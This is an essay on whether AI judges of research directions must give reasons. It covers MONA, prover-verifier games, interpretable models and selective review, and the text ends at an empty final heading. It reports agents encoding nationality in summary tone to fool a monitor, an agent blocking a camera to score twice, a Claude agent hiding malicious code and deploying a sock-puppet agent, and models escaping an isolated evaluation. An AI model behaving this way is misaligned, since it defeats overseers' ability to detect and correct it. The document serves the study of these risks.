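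The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it in only 70% of cases. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and a higher average meant it was using nationality somehow.

MONA agents scored roughly 0.4. Agents with ordinary training scored well above that while drawing almost no penalties from the monitor. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, which confirmed that they were using nationality. They had hidden it in the tone of their summaries. For example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical finances, with $355 a year left after expenses. The agents described a very low debt-to-income ratio for the Welsh teacher but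 warned that the English teacher's extremely low margin needed careful consideration.

The agent wrote a readable account of its reasons that the monitor accepted, but it based its decision on something else. A judge that a laboratory rewards for both good outcomes and acceptable justifications could do the same. The DeepMind researchers advise against full-length reinforcement learning when the reward also includes a monitor, unless the developers will tolerate hidden reasoning.

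The experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring causes the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent gained by mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that if breaking a safety rule earns more than keeping it, even after penalties from an imperfect monitor, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle. Further training can then make them better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that training can also favour motivated reasoning when the reward does not score the reasoning at all, as is usual for an outcome-trained judge.

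The researchers also used the loan setting to test approval based on outcomes directly. They kept the one-step training but scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy's loan decision was right. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed nationality to the copy. One-step training didn't prevent this once the approval itself depended on the outcome.

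#### Blocking the camera

The third setting is a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 for every move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in one box and stop. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera to block its view, then put both boxes in the hole. This earns 2 points before the deduction for moves, but it scores 0 on the designers' measure, which subtracts a point for the second box. The intended behaviour scores 1 point on both measures.

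Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data that DeepMind released, and adds a small pilot in which the overseer was itself a trained model:

| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with approval computed from an ideal strategy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, with approval from a trained model (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

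The result for ordinary training is not completely reliable, since the agent never learned the trick in one of DeepMind's three ordinary training runs. The last row suggests that imperfect approval can greatly reduce performance, but Heath trained those agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. An agent that fails at almost everything also has few chances to cheat.

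DeepMind's tests with deliberately noisy approval are more encouraging. As the overseer's estimates got worse, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, and when it looked too far ahead, it cheated again. But even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task properly when it looked far enough ahead but not too far.

These experiments measure the benefit of MONA much better than what it gives up. None of them contains a strategy like AlphaGo's 37th move, which was good but which no overseer could have recognised as good. In the coding and grid settings, the reward that MONA agents gave up had no real value. The loan setting comes closest to a real sacrifice, because the MONA agents made the wrong decision in about 30% of cases by the data's standard, though the researchers had decided in advance that this was the fairer result. A laboratory that turns down an unexplained research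 direction can't know whether it has prevented a hack or lost a discovery.

### The limits of the method

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the coding setting, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. That is difficult for research directions, since a persuasive proposal is a single step that can commit a laboratory to months of work.

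Agents trained with MONA will also score lower on the measured reward, almost by definition, because ordinary training maximises that reward and MONA doesn't. A laboratory comparing the two by that reward will choose the ordinary agent unless it has a separate, better measure, as the researchers did in the coding setting. Few laboratories have such a measure for the value of research.

The method also doesn't guarantee safety. It removes an incentive to cause harm, but an agent may still find, by chance, a harmful plan whose every step looks good, or pursue goals it learned elsewhere in training.

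The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought that those systems were too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify the loss, and that developers should try better monitoring first. They developed the method early so that it would be ready for agents whose strategies people can't follow.

Heath describes why the idea is hard to apply to science. An automated researcher rewarded for publishable results might learn to collect data selectively, stop when the results look good, or rewrite its hypothesis afterwards. An overseer who judges experiments by statistical significance would encourage all three practices, but one who checks only that the researcher followed a preregistered plan may be "too restrictive to discover anything".

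### When the reviewers are wrong too

The case for MONA depends on overseers being better judges of what they understand than of what they don't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives reasons to doubt that overseers are good judges of research at all. It describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is steering a body of research, which involves deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together are broad enough.

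Their historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Physics recovered because researchers could test their ideas and discard the ones that failed. The same process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

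The Institute's researchers think outcome training could fail in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect measurements and may discover a mistake only after a release.

Much of this supports caution about unexplained choices. AI systems may make different errors from humans, and reviewers aren't used to looking for them. The errors may also be correlated, because copies of one model share their training. The Institute's researchers imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten rest on one mistaken assumption, they provide far less evidence than they seem to. A laboratory that let one judge choose every direction would run a similar risk, because the judge's blind spots would affect the whole programme.

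Reviewers' approval doesn't remove the problem, though, and training on approval can make it worse. An AI system that learns to produce work people approve of will make fewer of the errors they catch, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones they miss. The Institute's researchers conclude that human feedback is not enough to train agents for these tasks, because approval doesn't show that the work is correct. MONA keeps agents to strategies that people understand, but its overseers would have the same weakness, because they could understand a strategy and still be wrong about it.

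The aether would have passed any requirement to justify it, because physicists found the case for it convincing. Michelson and Morley's experiment would have passed too, since they set out to measure the Earth's motion through the aether. So requiring reasons doesn't necessarily protect a shared mistake from correction, but it can exclude work that makes sense only to someone who already doubts the shared view.

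The paper even gives outcome training some support. One of the two approaches it considers most promising is to train models on easier tasks and rely on the skill to carry over, and one of its examples is training models to predict the results of alignment experiments. It adds that such training can be no better than the experiments that supply the answers. If a test of honesty doesn't measure honesty, even a model that predicts its results perfectly isn't predicting honesty.

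### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his estimate as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

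Part of the reason is how developers train AI systems. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that training gives a system an incentive to get high scores but doesn't teach it to help people. They also argued that more capable systems are learning to game the grading.

Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the agent encountered the project's maintainer, it hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Incidents like this one make it harder to defend the DeepMind researchers' view that the risks were still limited.

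The warning applies to outcome-trained judges, which learn from scores, but human approval is also a score. The agent in Christiano's example was trying to win over a reviewer. Hinton said at the same event that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. If a system is good at persuasion, requiring it to explain its proposals gives it another grader to game.

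In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from that month, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as expecting better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

### When a missed discovery costs less

The usual argument for accepting the loss is that missing a discovery is less bad than making a mistake that keeps doing harm unnoticed. But missed discoveries also go unnoticed, because nobody sees the result of a project that never ran. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how long each loss lasts.

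Suppose a direction has failed review and the laboratory is deciding whether to fund it anyway. It has a chance s of producing a discovery that the replacement project wouldn't. The discovery would be worth v a year, and if the laboratory passes it up, somebody else will make it after T_m years. The direction also has a chance b of misleading people in a way that its own results don't reveal. The replacement, which passed review, has a chance b′ of doing the same. Either error does harm h a year for T_e years, until someone notices it. Rejecting the direction is the better choice when

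(b − b′) × h × T_e > s × v × T_m

If a rejected direction had a 20% chance of leading to a discovery that somebody else would make in two years, the expected loss from rejecting it would be 0.4v. The table shows how long an error would have to go unnoticed for rejection to be worth it if the direction also had a 5% chance of misleading people.

| Yearly harm from an error | Replacement has a 2.5% chance of misleading | Replacement has a 4.5% chance of misleading |
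|---|---|---|
| Equal to the discovery's yearly value | 16 years | 80 years |
| 10 times as large | 1.6 years | 8 years |
| 100 times as large | 2 months | 10 months |

The probabilities in the table are invented, but they illustrate when the view holds. If errors do about as much harm as discoveries do good, the requirement is worth the loss only when errors go uncorrected for a very long time. That will be rare in fields where other people soon test or use a result. The requirement is much easier to justify where a wrong result could do far more harm than a right one would do good, as when a developer relies on a flawed safety test to release a system.

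The reduction in risk, b − b′, matters as much as the size of the harm. If bad proposals can come with justifications as convincing as those for good ones, passing review is weak evidence that a direction is good, and the requirement gives up discoveries with almost no reduction in risk. A larger harm doesn't change that, because the benefit is the harm multiplied by the reduction in risk, which is zero if the risk doesn't fall. Supporters of the requirement therefore need evidence that reviewers catch bad directions, not only that bad directions are dangerous.

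Assuming a two-year wait also favors the requirement. Two years is reasonable for an idea that several groups are close to having, but nobody else is likely to propose the best of the non-obvious bets. If the wait is twenty years, every figure in the table is ten times as large.

In alignment research, the loss can be enormous either way. A misleading result could persuade a developer that a dangerous system is safe, and a missed method might have been the one that made the system safe. Patel says the current hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while progress is speeding up. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down, so there may not be two years to wait for somebody else to think of the missed method.

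*Automated alignment is harder than you think* offers a reason to prefer missing a real solution to accepting a false one. Researchers who find no solution know that they have failed, while those who accept a false one go ahead with confidence. Knowing that they have failed is valuable if developers respond by stopping, but Christiano doubts that they could do so easily. Security at the leading laboratories is weak enough that someone might steal a system whose release they had delayed, and Christiano doesn't think the laboratories have mature enough governance to notice when things start to go wrong. Knowing that it hasn't found a solution is much less useful to a laboratory that would release its next model anyway.

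## The view that finding and explaining can be separated

A laboratory may be able to get justifications for proposals without giving up good research. It could train one model only on the outcomes of its choices, not on anything it writes, and train a second model to justify those choices. The first model would then make the same choices as if no one had asked for explanations.

The best-known evidence for a legibility tax is Kirchner and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics. They suspected that the experiment made the tax look larger than it is, and their reason led to the idea of using two models.

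### How OpenAI measured the tax

The experiment used word problems like this one: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. How old is Shawna's father? Each problem has one right answer (here, 45), and a program can check it.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward that depended only on whether its answers were correct, so almost nothing in the training kept its text readable. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

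The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. The contractors could do this reliably for solutions the model wrote before this training. They were slower and less accurate on later ones, and the drop was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

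The researchers then used the prover-verifier game to try to keep the solutions readable. Neural networks won't satisfy completeness and soundness perfectly, so the researchers aimed for looser versions. The helpful prover should usually be correct, and the verifier should usually accept its correct solutions and rarely accept a wrong one from a prover with limited training in deception.

They split the problems in half, one half for the prover and one for the verifier, and trained the models in rounds:

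1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover practises on its own problems. Its instructions tell it at random to play the helpful or the sneaky role.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's next set of training examples. The verifier starts again from its original state and learns from the new mixture, so old tricks stop working.

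The prover's reward shows where a tax could come from. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the prover's role if it is right when the prover is helpful or wrong when the prover is sneaky.

| | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing than average (V′ > 0) | +V′ | −V′ |
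| Average or less convincing | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses a full point for a right answer that the verifier rates as unconvincing, which can be more than it loses for a wrong answer rated as mildly convincing. The researchers deliberately put persuasion first. When they tried a reward that always ranked solutions that fit the prover's role above those that didn't, training went worse. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without checking the mathematics.

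After several rounds with the first reward, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. But OpenAI says its accuracy improved half as much as that of the model trained only for correctness. The helpful prover's final accuracy was 60% and the other model's was 80%, the figures Kim and Lee cite.

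The sneaky solutions improved too. In OpenAI's example from the first round, the prover multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. By the third round, it calculates Shawna's age as 15 by multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, and every later step follows correctly. Contractors found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge in a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so this method trains a model to deceive skillfully as well as to explain clearly.

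The method worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover by the right amount. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power did well. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and in one sample the prover gave an answer in dollars to a question about Shawna's family. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't get harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's answers became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

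### Why the tax may be smaller

In this experiment the prover's working was also its explanation, so it had to solve each problem in the text that the verifier would grade. Kirchner and colleagues thought this could have limited its accuracy and that their estimate of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic". They proposed letting one model work without this constraint and training another to turn the working into a justification that people could follow.

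The comparison also shows the correctness-only model at its least legible. The researchers could have stopped its training earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

None of this shows that the tax is small in other subjects, because the problems were easy, their solutions were fairly standard, and the researchers used a single dataset. They said that their own method needs known answers and that judgments like recognising a face are difficult to explain. Both limits apply just as much when a second model does the explaining.

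### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built a version of the two-model system. They trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. Then they froze this solver and trained another copy of the original model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working.

The translator plays two roles. As the faithful translator, it must keep the solver's answer and present it as convincingly as it can. As the sneaky translator, it is also given the correct answer and must argue for a different one. Over eight rounds of training, the verifier, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

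Kim and Lee prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of the translator's correct solutions, and no wrong solution can pass. In the proof, the verifier commits to a scoring rule and the translator then gives its best response. The result does not require the solver to be right.

Their accuracy figures come from 1,024 test problems:

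| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. This rate is less impressive because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and required it to end with that answer. A translator also counts as "faithful" whenever the two answers match, even if it discards all of the solver's reasoning and writes something unrelated.

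The experiment provides much less evidence that the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They judged from samples that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but a translation can be both and still leave out a step the reader needs. In one of their samples, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The final faithful translation gives 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The final sneaky translation takes the same two steps and answers 126. A reader has to add the two numbers to tell which answer is right.

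The 22.3% figure is a poor guide to how much accuracy separation saves. Kim and Lee's ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used different models from Kirchner and colleagues, changed parts of the training, and stopped after the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. The legible model got a quarter fewer answers right than the correctness-only model in the original experiment, and about 60% fewer in this reproduction.

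These figures also don't measure the full effect of an explanation requirement, because the 56.9% counts every answer the translator gave, whether or not the verifier accepted it. A laboratory that funds only accepted proposals would lose any right answers that the verifier rejected. Separation keeps the demand for reasons from distorting what the judge learns, but reviewers can still reject the judge's best pick.

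### Can weaker readers follow stronger models?

Another way to study the tax is to compare many models and see whether the most accurate are also the hardest to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the working a model writes before it answers) from 12 openly available models. The problems came from competition mathematics, law-school logic tests and graduate-level science.

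The researchers took traces that had led to right answers, cut each off at many points, and gave the part before each cut to small models to finish. A model's traces scored well if the small models often reached the right answer, averaged over the cut-off points. This tests whether a trace is useful to a weaker reader, which a short or tidy trace may not be.

More accurate models tended to produce less useful traces (correlation −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came eleventh for usefulness. The relationship is loose, though. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and its traces were the most useful. Nobody had trained these models specifically to help weaker readers, so Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is inevitable or developers haven't tried to remove it.

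They also had small models act as monitors and judge whether a complete trace was correct. In some tests, a larger model had inserted an error partway through the trace and carried it to the end. In mathematics, the monitors were much better at judging traces from models whose traces had scored well for usefulness. In one test, that score had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of the monitors' alarms that were justified. With logic problems, the alarms were again more reliable, but the monitors didn't catch more of the errors. With science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length.

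Roytburg and colleagues think the difference comes from what the reader has to know. A small model can redo a line of algebra, but clear writing won't help it check a chemical fact it has never learned. Research proposals are more like the science questions. The case for a new training method might depend on how similar methods behaved in experiments the reviewer has never seen, and a translator can state those results clearly without making them easier to check.

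The study includes no human readers, and it leaves out leading proprietary models because their developers release only summaries of the traces. It also can't show that making a trace more useful would make a monitor more accurate, since something else may cause both.

### What carries over to research proposals

A good translator can find a short argument for any right answer to a school mathematics problem, because one always exists, but a good research direction may not have a convincing argument for it yet. If the translator writes an honest case for such a direction, reviewers will reject it, though they may accept a dishonest one.

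The translator may also have very little to translate. Kim and Lee's solver wrote out its steps, so the translator only had to tidy them up. An outcome-trained judge might give only a score, or a reason as useless as "more recent", which Mule and colleagues' model gave. The translator would then have to build its own case from the literature. That could take as much skill as choosing the direction did, and the translator isn't trained to do it.

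#### Training without an answer key

Kim and Lee's method needs known answers throughout. The verifier learns from them, the sneaky translator has to avoid them, and the faithful translator's reward depends on whether the solver was right. New research proposals have no known answers, because nobody has carried them out.

Finished research is a partial substitute for problems with known answers. A laboratory could take Mule and colleagues' 11,488 pairs of ideas, have a translator argue for the judge's pick in each, and train a verifier to predict which idea actually scored higher. The verifier's skill might not carry over to new kinds of proposal, however. Kirchner and colleagues thought that training on many subjects might make legibility carry over to subjects without known answers, but they didn't test this.

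The mathematical guarantee wouldn't hold even with results to learn from. Kim and Lee's proof requires that a perfect verifier exist. One can exist in arithmetic because the problem determines the answer. Two short descriptions of research ideas don't determine which will score higher, since that also depends on how well people carry out the work and on luck. A verifier trained on results would sometimes lose points for accepting a sound argument when the idea happened to fail.

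#### Arguing for the judge's mistakes

A faithful translator has to defend the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, which was 43% of the time in Kim and Lee's test. They acknowledge in their proof that on those problems the faithful and sneaky translators have the same job, which is to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

The reward they used in practice discourages this only a little. When the solver was wrong, a translation that scored above average with the verifier lost points in proportion to its score, up to a maximum of about 1.7 with four attempts at each problem. A translation that scored below average lost a flat 2 points, so the translator still did better by being fairly convincing. Even this weak correction requires the trainers to know when the solver is wrong.

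Suppose that a research judge picks the better direction 71% of the time, and that reviewers accept 90% of the translator's cases for its right picks. The value of the justifications then depends on how often the reviewers accept cases for the wrong ones:

| Reviewers accept this share of cases for wrong picks | Share of accepted picks that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 71% |
| 45% | 83% |
| 9% | 96% |

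In the first row, the laboratory uses a translator and a review but learns nothing from them. A translator that only becomes more persuasive brings the laboratory closer to that result, because it raises acceptance of right and wrong picks alike.

#### Checking an argument piece by piece

Reviewers could question the translator as well as read what it wrote. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can safely accept a model's claim by checking parts of the argument for it, without seeing how the model reached the claim.

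One of their examples is a conference schedule that a model labels free of conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random and checks each against the records. If every faulty schedule breaks at least a quarter of its requirements, eleven random checks will expose a faulty one more than 95% of the time, however capable the model is. More checks make the organiser less likely to accept a faulty schedule but more likely to reject a good one, because any check can be done wrong.

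The guarantee holds only if the claim is definitely true or false and each check has a known minimum chance of catching a false claim. Research proposals meet neither condition. "This direction is worth funding" is a bet about the future. A reviewer can usefully check that a cited result exists, or that an experiment has enough participants to detect the expected effect, but a poor direction can pass every such check, and nobody knows how often that happens.

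Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. So questioning doesn't reliably sort good answers from bad, even on questions that have a right answer.

### Judges that people can read directly

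Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to using a second model to explain a black box, which in this debate means a model whose workings are too complicated to follow or are a trade secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should instead build models they can understand from the start.

Rudin argues that separate explanations of a black box "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the reader doesn't know which. An explanation can also give the right prediction for the wrong reason. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a simpler model that relied on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not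 use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

This objection applies to explanations of how a model works, not to evidence for a research direction. It matters here if reviewers use the translator's text to learn about the judge, such as whether it favours projects that would give it more computing power.

#### The case that readable models cost nothing

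Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy requires giving up interpretability. The argument is mostly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Being able to read a model can even help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. The team made larger improvements by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

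One of Rudin's methods chooses the model f that minimises

(share of training examples that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

where λ is the extra error that the designer will accept to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This sets a price for simplicity in advance. Rudin's claim is that, for many problems, the designer ends up paying almost nothing.

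Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models can predict noisy outcomes about as well as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict them about equally well, which the statistician Breiman named the Rashomon effect. If enough models are nearly tied for best, some of them are likely to be simple. Noise also hurts complicated models, because they fit accidents in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Rudin accepts that the argument may apply less where outcomes have little noise. For example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Complex neural networks dominate such problems in images and language.

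#### The evidence on the other side

The strongest recent evidence against Rudin shows a small advantage for black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Black boxes averaged 0.917, and a readable model that adds up each feature's separate effect got 0.900. They also turned explanations of the black boxes back into predictions, and the best method for this got 0.895.

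Selbæk and Hammer think these results count against Rudin's view but don't settle the debate, because a user could keep the more accurate black box and get nearly all the information the readable model contains. But the readable model lost only 0.017, a small loss that Rudin could fairly accept. They also point out that an explanation can contain a lot of information that nobody can take in. For example, an explanation that spread its content across forty features would score well on their test but be useless to a reader.

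Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 datasets on which readable additive models were competitive with five kinds of black box. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes 16 drug-research tasks on which opaque models were slightly more accurate than readable ones, and a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off.

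A readable model may instead take more of people's time to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that such a model can match an opaque one only if specialists build a lot of their knowledge into it. Rudin agrees that this takes effort but thinks it is worthwhile when the stakes are high. It is harder to do for choosing research, because if outcome training is valuable for picking up what experts can't put into words, the experts may not be able to supply the features that a readable model needs.

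#### Where research falls

Predicting research success partly resembles both of Rudin's kinds of problem. The outcomes are very noisy, which favours simple models. But proposals are text, where complex networks do best, and somebody has to decide which features of the text a simple model should use.

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, general models given expert criteria did far worse than models trained on publication records. This result may not count against readable judges in general, because experts wrote the criteria and nobody adjusted them to fit the data. Rudin would have an algorithm search for the few rules that best predicted the outcomes, and those might be rules that no expert would have suggested.

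Two judges with the same overall accuracy may also make different choices. Very different models can be right equally often (the Rashomon effect), so a simple judge and an opaque one could each pick the better of two directions 70% of the time and still disagree about the best of a thousand. The laboratory mainly cares about that top choice, and average accuracy is weak evidence of which judge makes it better.

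Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate a readable model would be. A laboratory could make this comparison for research judges. It would fit a short scoring rule to the same records that trained the opaque judge, then fund a few top picks from each and compare the results. If the rule did about as well, the laboratory could use it in place of the opaque judge. Reviewers could then read the actual reasons for each score, without needing a translator to explain them.

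## The view that only high-stakes choices need an explanation

Rudin's case for readable models is about high-stakes decisions, and most laboratory decisions aren't high-stakes. If an experiment takes an afternoon and harms nobody when it fails, running it may take less time than arguing about it. Some people would therefore require explanations only for research directions that are expensive, hard to undo or dangerous. For the rest, they would rely on the outcome-trained judge because of its track record, and the results would show how well it had chosen.

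### What selective review covers

Suppose a laboratory plans 100 research directions. Ninety cost 1 unit each and ten cost 30 units each, for a total of 390 units. If reviewers look only at the ten large directions, they examine 10% of the decisions but 77% of the spending.

Reviewing only the large directions also saves a lot of work. If each review takes staff time worth half a unit, the total cost is 5 units instead of the 50 needed to review everything. A review adds 50% to the cost of a cheap direction, so it saves money only if reviewers stop more than half of the cheap directions they see. For large directions, stopping one worthless direction in sixty is enough to cover the cost of the reviews.

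The judge can also make non-obvious bets on the cheap directions, since reviewers can't reject them. How much value this protects depends on how value varies with cost. If a direction's expected value is proportional to its cost, 77% of the value still needs the reviewers' approval, but if a cheap direction is typically worth as much as an expensive one, only 10% does.

### Choosing a trigger

The laboratory needs a trigger, which is a feature of a direction that makes a justification compulsory. Each plausible trigger has a gap:

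| Trigger | What reviewers would see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Directions above a spending limit | Cheap work that does great harm |
| Reversibility | Work whose effects nobody could undo | Work that people wrongly thought they could contain |
| Hazard | Work with a known way of causing serious harm | Dangers nobody has thought of |
| The judge's confidence | Directions the judge is unsure about | Mistakes the judge is sure about |
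| Distance from past work | Directions unlike earlier research | Familiar work that rests on a shared mistake |

Cost is the easiest measure of a proposal's stakes to apply. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) increases scrutiny with cost in its main grant programme. Two reviewers assess a request for up to €450,000, and the fund adds another reviewer for each further €200,000. But the cost of research is a poor guide to the harm a wrong result could do. For example, a test that takes only a week might wrongly find a model honest, and a developer might then release the model because of it.

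Reversibility comes closer to what people worry about, but someone has to predict whether a choice can be reversed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation cut off from the internet. Its models got around the controls and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anyone who had classed that evaluation as reversible because it was isolated would have been wrong.

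OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Thresholds like these work only for dangers someone has already identified.

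Requiring an explanation when a proposal departs far from past work would send reviewers the unusual proposals, which they are most likely to misjudge. It might also burden some of the most productive research. Zhuang and Acuna (2019) studied 920,000 publications from 170,000 grants awarded by the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health, using machine learning to score how novel each grant was when it was awarded. More novel grants led to more citations, even after controlling for award size, team size and journal prestige. The study covered only funded grants, so it doesn't show how well rejected novel proposals would have done.

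### Relying on the judge's confidence

Gong and colleagues propose triaging research pitches by the confidence of their models, which predict a journal's prestige tier from a short pitch. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tier it chooses. Pitches with high-confidence predictions would go straight to acceptance or rejection, and reviewers would focus on the rest.

The models averaged 94.6% accuracy across eight social sciences on the 10% of cases where they were most confident. The average by field ranged from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Over all cases, individual models scored between about 50% and 86%, so high confidence was a good sign that an answer was correct.

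A judge's confidence is not always a good guide to its accuracy. The management experts' confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, was right about 32% of the time, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 60 percentage points. A laboratory would have to test a judge's confidence against known outcomes before relying on it, and keep testing afterwards because standards can change. In management, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 put about 50% too many recent pitches in the top tier because journals' standards had risen.

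The 94.6% also rests on small samples. The tenth of cases each model was surest of contained 20 pitches in most fields and 12 in management. Accuracy could fall quickly outside that tenth. One management model was right about all 12 of its surest pitches but only 6 of the next 12.

The 94.6% covers all four tiers, so it includes confident predictions that a pitch is bad. In most fields, the models were right more often when they chose the bottom tier than when they chose the top one. In communication research, the best model's bottom-tier choices were right 93% of the time and its top-tier choices 53% of the time. Confident rejections save reviewers' time, but a laboratory still has to decide which of the remaining pitches to fund.

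The test also contained equal numbers of pitches from each tier, whereas outstanding ideas are rare. If only one pitch in twenty belonged in the top tier and the communication model made errors at the same rates, its top-tier choices would be right about 15% of the time. Funding only its most confident choices would improve that figure, but a laboratory can't assume that the model will be as accurate on real pitches as it was on a balanced test.

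#### Confidence about the wrong thing

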